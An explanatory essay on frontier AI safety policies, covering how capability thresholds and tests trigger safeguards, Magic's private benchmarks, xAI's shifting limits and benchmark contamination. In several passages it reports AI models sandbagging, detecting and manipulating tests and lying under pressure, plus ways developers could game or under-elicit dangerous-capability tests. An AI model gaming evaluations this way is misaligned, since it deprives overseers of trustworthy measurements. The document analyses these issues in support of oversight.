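# Private benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds in AI safety policies

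## What a safety trigger consists of and which parts can be secret

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. The risks are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that accelerate AI research or escape human control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a voluntary commitment to write their own policies, and four more joined them later. Since 1 January 2026, however, California has required large developers to publish such a policy, under a law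 that Anthropic endorsed.

Most of the policies contain triggers. A trigger is a rule that combines a test, a threshold and a required response. If a model reaches the threshold on the test, the developer must take specified steps before releasing it or training it further. The threshold can be a score or a described level of capability. A developer can publish the whole rule or keep parts of it secret, and what outsiders can check depends on which parts are secret.

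### From a test to a decision

Developers test models in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring key, which lets testers compare models. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from a model. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Because the purpose is to learn the worst a model could do, testers also try to bring out its full capability, which is called elicitation. They may train a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, give it suitable tools, and let it work until its performance levels off.

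Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (current version April 2026) contains an unusually complete trigger. One danger the framework covers is an AI system that helps attackers break into a network with typical defences and so cause mass casualties or heavy financial loss. Testers begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a single machine or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string of text. They record pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If pass@10 is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" for this risk. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete.

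Those harder tests include simulated corporate networks with many machines and standard defences. If a model gets through even one of them from start to finish without setting off an alarm, that confirms the "high" rating. Meta may then deploy the model only with safeguards shown to bring the risk back down. The company's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk decide on both the rating and the release, and they can ask for more tests first.

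### The six parts of a trigger

Any complete trigger has six parts, and Meta's rule for cyberattacks shows what each looks like:

1. The risk it covers: an AI-assisted break-in with catastrophic results.
2. The test design, meaning what the test should measure and the evidence that it does: simple hacking tasks as an early sign of the ability to attack real networks.
3. The test content, meaning the questions, answers and scoring key: the individual challenges and their hidden strings.
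4. The threshold: 75% pass@10 in any category.
5. The result: the score that a particular model obtains.
6. The required response: no deployment until harder tests are complete, and after a confirmed "high" rating, no deployment without adequate safeguards.

The meaning of each part depends on the others. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. This reaches the 75% threshold when *p* is about 0.13, so a model can meet the threshold while failing about 87% of its attempts. A reader who knew the 75% figure but not the number of attempts would think the threshold allows far more capability than it does.

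A developer can publish or withhold each part separately. Meta publicly describes its threat scenarios but leaves out their individual steps, and explains that it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. xAI, which develops the Grok models, publishes the threshold for a biology and chemistry test but keeps the questions private. According to the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces from the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro (the descriptive document that accompanies the release), the model had reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, an early-warning line, but not the critical level beyond it. That sentence gives a verdict without a score. A developer that publishes only verdicts discloses much less than one that also publishes the numbers behind them, but it still discloses something.

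Readers can check different things depending on which part of the trigger is missing. If they have the threshold and the score but not the questions, they can confirm that the developer compared the two correctly, but they have to take the measurement on trust. A reader who has the questions but not the threshold can test a released model but can't tell whether its score should have led to anything. The response can also be missing, which leaves the trigger incomplete even when the threshold is public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks grades AI companies, found no link between xAI's numerical limits and any specific safeguard.

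### Undisclosed, vague and unset thresholds

When a policy gives no number, an outsider cannot easily tell why. The developer may have set a threshold and kept it confidential, described a threshold so loosely that two careful people would apply it differently, or not chosen one yet. An assessor could tell these cases apart by asking to see, in confidence, the exact level at which the developer would act. A developer with an undisclosed threshold could provide a document, one with a vague threshold could only repeat the public wording, and one that had not set a threshold would have nothing to provide.

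Vague wording is common, and most of it concerns "uplift", the extra help that a model gives a person beyond what other tools offer. METR quotes Amazon's policy on "material uplift" towards a weapon and Microsoft's on "meaningful uplift", neither of which comes with an amount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies its first weapons threshold to systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that they leave room for different models and contexts while the science is young. That is a reasonable point about early research, but the same flexibility makes it hard for anyone else to hold the developer to the wording.

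A threshold stated in words can still be specific. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. People could dispute the measurements, but they would share a definition of the threshold.

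Developers often admit that they have not set a threshold. In its policy effective May 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and wrote that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". OpenAI keeps a list of research categories that it cannot yet measure rigorously, including "sandbagging", a model's tendency to perform differently under test than in real use. Meta has numerical thresholds for break-ins, but it still intends to build tests for mass fraud and set thresholds for them.

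Fixed but undisclosed thresholds are harder to find, though Anthropic has had something close to one. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company nevertheless kept a list of particular weapons capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and it shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A member of the public who read only the policy's loose wording would have underestimated how much Anthropic had written down. A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that general language conceals a precise rule. Anthropic's July 2026 policy states that the company cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations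 will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The difference between a secret threshold, a vague one and none at all matters most when a result comes in. If a developer has recorded a threshold beforehand, even privately, an assessor can later compare it with the score. If the threshold is vague, the developer can decide what it meant after seeing the score. A developer with no threshold can choose one just above the score.

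In December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, the same number as in March. Nine contained capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the coding start-up Magic and the Emirati company G42. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Most of the nine companies described their thresholds in words, and METR named xAI and Magic as the two that relied heavily on numbers. Six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published no policy, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

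METR's count records whether a policy contains a given element, not the element's quality. For example, METR counts eight policies as having conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve policies and found that companies generally fail to define thresholds for pausing development. Both findings can be true because a developer can promise to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate without specifying the capability level at which it must assess them.

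The number of developers with published policies at the end of 2026 is uncertain. METR had not replaced its December survey by November, and the California law may well have increased the number. The Future of Life Institute, which covers a smaller group, found that five of nine leading developers had published policies by 3 June 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four had not (DeepSeek, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral). Thresholds were still mostly qualitative. The institute judged Google DeepMind's to be entirely so and OpenAI's mainly so, while Meta had moved towards numbers with its new cyber tests.

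### Secret from whom

Calling a test "private" does not specify who is unable to see it. A developer has at least five audiences to consider: the public, its competitors, possible attackers, the team that trains the model, and the model itself. Withholding information from one of them may not keep it from the others.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that explains what dangers its models pose and why it thinks them acceptable. At least 200 employees receive the full text, other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version, and the public receives a redacted version. When an outside organisation reviews a report, Anthropic removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Its redactions are meant to keep intellectual property from competitors and to protect public safety by withholding information from people who might use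 it to cause harm.

When outsiders consider who should not see a test, they are most likely to forget the developer's own training team. Gaming a test means changing the score without changing the property the test should measure. In ordinary benchmark competitions, a developer would game a test to score higher. When the test measures a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason to score lower, since a lower score avoids the burdensome response that a high one would trigger. Suppose a developer tests how often its model answers restricted questions about pathogens, and its training team has the questions. The team could lower the score by training the model to refuse exactly those questions, while leaving it willing to answer a thousand similar ones and therefore just as dangerous. Hiding the questions from the public would not prevent this, because the people with the motive and the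 means work for the developer. The team can also game the test unintentionally. If it checks the same test every week and keeps the changes that lower the score, the model will gradually become fitted to that test.

The remedy is to keep some evaluations from the people who train the model. Meta states that it withholds certain evaluations from its training teams to reduce overfitting, which is the drift just described. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends an appropriate separation of duties between the people who develop a model and the people who assess it. But Meta's simple hacking challenges may come from past competitions or from Cybench, a published benchmark, and its training staff can read those as easily as anyone else. For such tasks, the company depends on staff leaving them out of training. Readers of Meta's policy also have to take the company's word that it keeps evaluations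 from its training teams.

Withholding test questions from the public helps prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, because developers gather much of that data from the public internet. But a model may still recognise an unpublished question as a test from its form, and behave differently as a result. Meta tries to allow for this when it interprets results, and Anthropic warns that its models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

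In the table below, "private" has its most common meaning, withheld from the public. The table sorts individual triggers, so one policy can appear in two cells. The empty cell is for triggers that combine a published test with a confidential threshold.

| | Public threshold | Private threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | xAI (loss of control) | — |
| Private test | xAI (biological and chemical weapons) | Magic |

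## Reading a policy that contains a private trigger

The coding start-up Magic published its *AGI Readiness Policy* in 2024, when few developers had a safety policy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) METR, in its first survey of such documents, discussed those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and mentioned Magic's in a footnote. Magic's policy is still worth reading closely because it contains both a public trigger and a private one. Stelling and colleagues reproduce its main provisions in their study of twelve policies, which they carried out for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

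### The public threshold and the private one

The public trigger uses LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from competitive programming websites. If a Magic model scored above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or any public release.

Magic chose its 50% threshold by looking at its competitors' scores on LiveCodeBench. The best public model on its list, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came next with 43.9%. The threshold therefore marked where Magic would overtake its competitors, which is not necessarily where a coding model becomes dangerous. Stelling and colleagues object that the choice of LiveCodeBench seems arbitrary, since Magic did not connect it to any account of how harm would occur.

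Even with a public number like this one, the rule for Magic's own models doesn't specify a time window for the test problems. Magic listed each model's score on problems that appeared after the model's estimated knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data end, which reduces the risk of contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score therefore covered two months of problems and GPT-4 Turbo's covered thirteen. A shorter window contains fewer problems, so its scores are noisier. If a window held 100 problems, the standard error of a score near 50% would be 5 percentage points, about four times the gap between Claude's score and the threshold. Still, an outsider with access to the model could repeat the test well enough to notice if the model had clearly crossed the threshold.

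Readers can learn much less from the private trigger. Magic had "a set of private benchmarks" for measuring its product's skill at software engineering, and it planned to run them on leading public models as well. If Magic's model did significantly better than the public models, by "privately specified thresholds", the same commitments would apply as for a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench. The policy states the required response and the general idea behind the threshold, but not how many tests there are, what kind of programming they involve, or how large a lead counts as significant.

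Magic wrote that it "will have" private thresholds, so a reader cannot tell whether it had already set them in 2024 or planned to set them later. Magic also presented the private thresholds as an alternative to the public one, which suggests that crossing either is enough. But the provision on informing the board refers to thresholds on "the public and private benchmarks", which a company that wanted to avoid the consequences could read as requiring both.

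### What a crossing sets in motion

Magic's engineers run the benchmarks, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers", and a designated staff member reports the scores to the board every quarter. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to publish results or to notify a government if a model crossed a threshold. They also found no description of how the model's capabilities would be elicited, so an outsider could not judge whether a low score meant that the model was weak or that it had been poorly tested.

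Anyone with access to the model could check its LiveCodeBench score. But according to LLM Reference, an online catalogue of AI models, Magic never released LTM-2-mini, the research prototype it announced in August 2024, for download or through an API. For that model, the public trigger was as hard for outsiders to check as the private one. Even if a model is released, outsiders can check its score only after release, whereas Magic's trigger applies earlier, at the end of training.

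If the engineers see evidence that a threshold has been crossed, they must immediately tell the company's leadership and board. No outsider could observe this step. At most, the policy provides a written record, since the quarterly reports should show what the board knew and when, and a third-party assessor could ask to read them.

Magic then begins its dangerous-capability tests, which cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, models that copy themselves and sustain their own operation, and possibly biological weapons. The policy is fairly open about these tests, because it describes the level of danger Magic would look for in each. For cyberattacks, one sign would be a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. For biology, one sign would be a model that enables a non-expert to make a viable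 pandemic agent.

Magic uses the private benchmarks to help decide when to check whether a model is dangerous, not to make that judgment. The secrecy still matters because, if the private thresholds were too high and the LiveCodeBench test did not flag the model either, Magic would never apply its public definitions of danger. An outsider could not tell that situation from one in which Magic had no model that needed testing.

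Under the strictest provision, if Magic crosses a threshold before its dangerous-capability tests are ready, it must halt further model development until they are. Outsiders cannot see whether training has stopped, so they would have a better chance of noticing a breach after a release. If Magic launched a model that plainly outperformed every public competitor, and had published no fuller policy, anyone could point to the broken commitment, but the model would already be in use.

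The halt also lasts only until "adequate" tests exist, whatever those tests show, and Magic judges whether they are adequate. A separate provision covers bad results. If a risk passes a "red-line", Magic will adopt safeguards, which "in the worst case" include pausing development until it has contained the danger. Stelling and colleagues wanted an explicit threshold for that pause and a definition of sufficient containment.

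Outsiders could test some of the safeguards more easily than others. Magic committed to protecting its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, using recommendations from the research organisation RAND. Only someone with access to its systems could confirm that it had. It also named two measures that it "might employ" on release: training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its outputs. Users could test a released model's refusals themselves, but because the policy says "might", releasing a model without them would not clearly break it.

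### A threshold that moves with the competition

Magic's private threshold depends on how good other companies' models are. Suppose the best public model scores 40 on one of the private tests and Magic treats a lead of 10 points as significant. A Magic model then crosses the threshold at 50. If competitors' best model later scores 70, the threshold rises to 80. A Magic model that scores 75 would have crossed the original threshold but falls short of the new one, even though it could do as much harm in either case.

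A reasonable argument for a rule of this kind is that if attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere, one more model of the same ability may add little to the danger. Magic similarly allows for a higher threshold because public evidence might emerge that models beyond the old level can "freely proliferate" without a significant risk of catastrophe.

But comparing scores is not enough to support the argument, because a competitor's model may have filters and monitoring that Magic's lacks, making it less risky at the same level of ability. The release of a strong public model also doesn't show that it is safe, since perhaps nobody has misused it yet. Moreover, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never crosses a relative threshold, however capable its models become. If the leader uses the same kind of rule and advances in small steps, it may never gain a significant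 lead, and the whole field can advance without anyone having to start testing. Stelling and colleagues raise this concern about several companies that measure risk against their competitors, and warn that standards could weaken collectively.

Magic's board can also deliberately raise the threshold or replace the public and private benchmarks, with input from external security and AI safety advisers, who have no veto. Requiring board approval constrains the engineers and managers whose work a halt would disrupt. Readers could spot a new public threshold by comparing two versions of the policy, but a change to the private threshold would not alter the published text, so the public would not know that the board had voted.

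On the most natural reading, the relative threshold can also rise without a board vote. The board must approve changes to the stated rule, but each time a competitor releases a better model, the score needed to be "significantly better than publicly available models" goes up, so the rule takes effect at a higher level of ability.

The public trigger's 50% threshold is a fixed number, and leading public models passed it on LiveCodeBench long ago. In 2024, both the public and private thresholds meant that Magic should take special care if it moved ahead of the field. Read literally, the public trigger would now apply to a coding model far behind the leaders, while the private trigger still would not. A reader of the policy cannot tell which threshold Magic would treat as authoritative.

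Magic called the 2024 document an initial version. It promised to have the full set of tests and planned safeguards in place by the time it deployed a model beyond the coding frontier, and to describe the safeguards publicly. No fuller policy appears to have followed. In December 2025 METR's list of safety policies recorded updates by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none by Magic, and Stelling and colleagues were still grading the initial text. This does not show that Magic broke its promise, which took effect only if a model crossed a threshold or Magic prepared to release one at the frontier. Perhaps neither happened, or perhaps one did and Magic dealt with it internally or did nothing. The public record cannot settle which, because it contains neither the private scores nor the thresholds.

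### xAI's published limits

By contrast, the *Risk Management Framework* that xAI issued on 20 August 2025 contained two numerical conditions for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). For biological and chemical weapons, xAI had developed an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. For loss of control, xAI used MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. It would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time.

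Magic's thresholds concern how capable its model is, while xAI's limit on restricted questions concerns how reliably its system refuses to answer them. A system with extensive knowledge of pathogens could meet xAI's condition as long as its refusals and filters worked.

Anyone with access to a Grok model could run MASK and compare the result with the published limit. For biology and chemistry, outsiders knew the limit but had to rely on xAI for the score. They also didn't know the test conditions, such as whether the test included attempts to trick the model into answering. This matters because if each rewording of a question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, a user who tried twenty rewordings would succeed about 64% of the time.

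xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) illustrates both the value and the limits of publishing results. On xAI's own set of harmful requests, the two versions of the model complied at a rate of 0.00, which rose to no more than 0.02 when testers used jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. These rates are well below 1 in 20. But they concern harmful requests in general, whereas the limit concerned restricted biology and chemistry, so a reader cannot simply set one against the other. The same model card gives a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that act as agents. xAI's framework at the time had no limit for that test, and the poor result therefore had no stated consequence.

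A published limit can also be a bad one. AI Lab Watch, a project that grades AI companies' safety practices, argues in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The version on LessWrong, an online forum, adds that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the 1-in-20 limit, and that meeting it would be little evidence of safety. The criticism of MASK is persuasive, because a model could be honest on such a test and still be dangerous when it acts on its own. A limit that allows lying in almost half of cases is also lax even as a measure of honesty.

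Publishing the limit did, however, make this criticism possible. The LessWrong post also disputes the idea that coding agents pose no risk of loss of control, and points out that xAI's limit applied to deployed systems with no exception for particular uses. A critic could not have made a comparable objection to Magic, because its threshold was private.

xAI's limits have changed repeatedly. xAI's first draft (2025), from February, gave numbers only as examples. It applied to future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised an updated version within three months. In May Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reported that the company had missed that deadline. Stelling and colleagues note that the August framework no longer contained specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. They add that Grok 4, which xAI released in July,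 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The draft did not bind xAI, so this was not a breach. It does show how easily a company can drop a threshold at about the time one of its models passes it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the two limits from August. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) omits both the limits and the names of the benchmarks. The company now reviews unspecified "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, adds safety margins, and reaches "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework still refers to deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, but readers can no longer tell what the threshold is or whether xAI has set one.

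The newer framework is better in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. Using several kinds of evidence is also more sensible than relying on one honesty test. But xAI could have kept the numbers as minimum conditions and applied its broader judgment on top, instead of removing them.

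The old limits were public, so anyone can compare the December and June versions and see that the limits are gone. Stelling and colleagues give this as one reason for a company to state explicitly how much risk it will accept, since readers can then check later versions against the original and notice any weakening. They also recommend change logs that give reasons, because without them outsiders cannot easily tell a weakened commitment from a legitimate revision.

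### How SaferAI graded the policies

In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of Magic, xAI and ten other companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A score of 0% means that a policy does not mention what the criterion covers, and 100% means that it meets the highest possible standard.

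The median policy scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, while xAI scored 16%, Magic 11% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. This weakens the excuse that nobody yet knows how to write a better policy, since at least one company had already written each of those provisions. But the combined policy is hypothetical, and provisions from companies of very different sizes might not all suit one developer.

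Magic scored 25% both for defining its thresholds in words and for defining them in numbers, which on the study's scale means it addressed each partially and with limited information. The researchers commended its use of numbers and its comparison with public models, but asked that Magic at least describe the private benchmarks so that readers could see what the thresholds measured. The request is modest because Magic could describe the design of the tests while keeping their content private. For instance, it could explain that a test measures how well a model repairs faults in large unfamiliar programs, without releasing the programs.

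Better definitions would not have changed Magic's overall grade much. The two criteria make up about 4.4% of the total under the study's weights, so full marks on both would have raised Magic from 11% to roughly 14%. It lost far more on other criteria, with zeros for elicitation, third-party replication of its tests and sharing results. The scores for individual criteria are therefore a better guide to how secretive a policy is than the total, which mostly reflects other things.

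Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their method. Scoring requires judgment, and reasonable graders could disagree. Four researchers shared the scoring and review, and the study publishes the reasoning behind all 780 scores. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, and was completed before the removal of xAI's limits.

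A more serious limitation is that the criteria, like METR's count, do not measure quality. A company can score well for a clear threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

The study also covers only published policies, not model cards or companies' private practices. Two developers with the same public wording would therefore get the same score, even if one had a strict undisclosed threshold and the other a lax one. The researchers defend this by arguing that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly. They accept that a company with a low score may have good internal practices, that one with a high score may comply poorly with its policy, and that outsiders cannot tell when this is so without independent auditing.

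## Deciding whether to keep the test questions private

Keeping the questions secret can protect a test such as Magic's or xAI's, but how much depends on what the test measures. Publishing the questions makes some scores overstate a model's risk and others understate it.

### How a public test loses its value

The usual problem with publishing test questions is contamination, which happens most obviously when developers collect a benchmark's own files from the internet as training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several less direct routes. Blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions reproduce the structure of the questions. Collections of example answers used in the later stages of training include material modelled on the benchmark. Some practitioners also add the questions on purpose to raise a score. Developers can filter out text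 that matches a question word for word, but this misses paraphrases.

A developer can also tune a model to a test without using leaked questions, by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test's. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) discusses the suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix real faults in open-source programs. The president of Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin, told The Information in late 2025 that designing Devin to succeed on SWE-bench alone had not improved its work on real tasks.

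Developers then choose which results to publish. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the strongest.

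Keeping the questions private does not prevent this kind of selection. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, later tested the released model and measured about 10%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the higher figure probably came from a version that used more computing power. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but its chief research officer gave the higher one in the announcement.

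### How much contamination adds

OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for quality. The benchmark measured a capability that OpenAI's own safety policy tracks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the programmers' original fix or exact details of the task description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The test showed that the models had seen some of the tasks during training, but it did not measure how much this had raised their scores.

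Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured contamination by comparing models' accuracy on original benchmark questions with their accuracy on paraphrases that required the same skill. A model that has memorised the originals rather than learned the skill should do worse on the paraphrases. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for paraphrases that were harder than the originals, they found that the leak had added about 19 percentage points on average. Two models trained only on legitimate material showed no gain.

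They then ranked 47 publicly released models by the paraphrases and by the originals. The two orders were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

Most safety thresholds are absolute, so stable rankings offer little reassurance to someone relying on one. If contamination adds 19 points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but every model may cross the threshold. A relative threshold such as Magic's is less vulnerable because an error shared by all models cancels out.

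The 19-point figure comes from small Llama 2 models that researchers trained directly on the tests, so it is an estimate of what a leak can do and only weak evidence of the usual effect. Among the public models, the median difference from a clean baseline was zero, and the largest was 16 points, for one Qwen model on a mathematics test. All of these models are several generations old. The paraphrase method also misses models trained on the paraphrases themselves, and Xiao and Cheng needed newly written questions to catch them.

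*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found that suspicious gains were widespread but differed considerably between models, so two similar scores may deserve different amounts of trust. This finding is harder to reconcile with Xiao and Cheng's account of a shared error. If the finding holds for current models, a developer cannot correct the scores on a public test by subtracting the same amount from each.

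### Which way the error runs

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A model has memorised the answers to 30% of the set and can solve half of the remaining tasks unaided. It scores 30% plus half of 70%, or 65%, which crosses the threshold although its real ability is only 50%. The developer may then delay a release or add safeguards that the model did not need, which costs the developer money but does not endanger anyone.

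A developer that wants to avoid the threshold has no reason to leak these answers into training. It would do better to test the model poorly. Suppose another model would solve 70% of the tasks if testers gave it good tools and plenty of time, but solves only 45% with poor tools and an early cut-off. It then stays below the 60% threshold whether the questions are public or private. The two o3 results show that the amount of computing alone may change a score substantially. OpenAI had good reason to publicise the higher score, but a developer hoping to stay below a safety threshold would prefer the lower one.

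Dangerous-capability questions might help an attacker, but there are other reasons to keep them private. If a model scores 65% on a public test, its developer can blame memorisation and discount the result, even when the ability is real. That excuse is less plausible if the questions are unpublished. Keeping the questions from the training team also stops the team from lowering the score by teaching the model to refuse them, although testing a copy that no longer refuses mostly solves that problem.

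On tests of refusal and honesty, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. Under xAI's former limit, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Suppose a test has 200 such questions, and a model answers 16% of restricted questions that were not in its training data. If its training data included 150 of the test questions, each paired with a refusal, it refuses all 150 and answers 16% of the other 50, which is 8 questions. Its measured rate is 8 out of 200, or 4%, so it passes. But it will answer about 160 of every 1,000 new restricted questions from users, four times the rate measured on the test.

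*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that making questions public can inflate scores on an honesty-type test. The researchers hand-wrote new questions for one category of TruthfulQA, a public benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. To check that the new and public sets were equivalent, they confirmed that older models scored about the same on both, that the wording was similar in meaning, and that neither a trained classifier nor human volunteers could reliably tell the sets apart. They then tested twenty models, some of which scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher.

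These models are old, but an error of that size would matter for a limit like xAI's 50% on MASK. If familiarity with the questions lowered the measured dishonesty rate by 16 points, a model that was dishonest in 60% of cases would score 44% and pass. The argument for keeping xAI's biology and chemistry questions private also applied to its honesty questions.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger fall in accuracy for a model that screens prompts for harm, from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The new prompts also used different kinds of attack, so contamination may explain only part of the difference.

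### What happens if the private test measures something else

In all of these examples, the private questions are assumed to measure the same thing as the public ones. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues used a simulated market to explore what happens when the two sets measure different things.

Six simulated developers each have a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark gives these abilities different weights, and a developer's score is the weighted sum plus random noise. The developers do not know the exact weights, so they estimate them from their scores and from what each benchmark is supposed to cover, and then decide what to invest in. Over 40 monthly rounds they compete for 51 groups of customers, while funders, a regulator and the media react to events. The developers, funders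 and regulator are controlled by language models in some runs and follow fixed rules in others.

The researchers measured the gap between each published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. They calculated satisfaction from the developers' true abilities, so a large positive gap means the score overstates what customers receive. They then compared a market where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all 13 were private. In the private market, they scored the benchmarks with somewhat different weights and published the results after a delay. The change in weights represented several things, including memorisation, training towards the test and differences in how people write hidden questions.

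When language models made the decisions, keeping the test questions private narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When the decisions followed fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine.

The clinical reasoning benchmark shows why the result was uneven. Its public version gave knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35. But the 13 benchmarks as a group rewarded reasoning more than knowledge, so the developers had become better at reasoning. The private version moved some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, so scores rose although nobody's ability had changed. For example, a hypothetical developer with 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning would score 0.605 on the public version and 0.65 on a private version that weighted the two equally. When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed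 only how they reported the results, no benchmark widened consistently.

The counts of ten and three should have little influence on a decision about a safety policy. Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and when they started the simulation with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the rule-based runs. In those runs, the new weights alone accounted for at least 93% of the change, so hardly any of it came from developers investing differently. The simulation also leaves out the internal capability tests that safety policies depend on. The researchers present it as a way to generate hypotheses and do not claim to predict a real market.

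A developer that replaces a public test with a private one still needs evidence that the two measure the same property, such as the checks Haimes and colleagues ran on their new questions. Otherwise, the new test may be free of contamination but produce wrong results.

### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private while publishing its design. Their definition of content includes the questions, the answers, and the formula that combines the answers into a score. They would also hide scoring thresholds, partly based on economic models of secret scoring rules, but a developer can accept their argument about questions without accepting the one about thresholds.

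The SAT, the American university admissions test, is an established example of a test with private questions. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the live questions confidential and supervises the exam. It also publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades. An admissions officer can therefore judge whether the test is useful without seeing the live questions.

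Their second case is the face recognition testing programme of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST runs companies' algorithms on images the companies have not seen, and often keeps those images secret afterwards. It publishes its procedures, each algorithm's error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Truong and colleagues rate the design as only moderately open, because outsiders have a limited view of the specific tasks, but they consider the programme highly trusted. NIST's lack of a commercial stake in which algorithm wins helps explain that trust.

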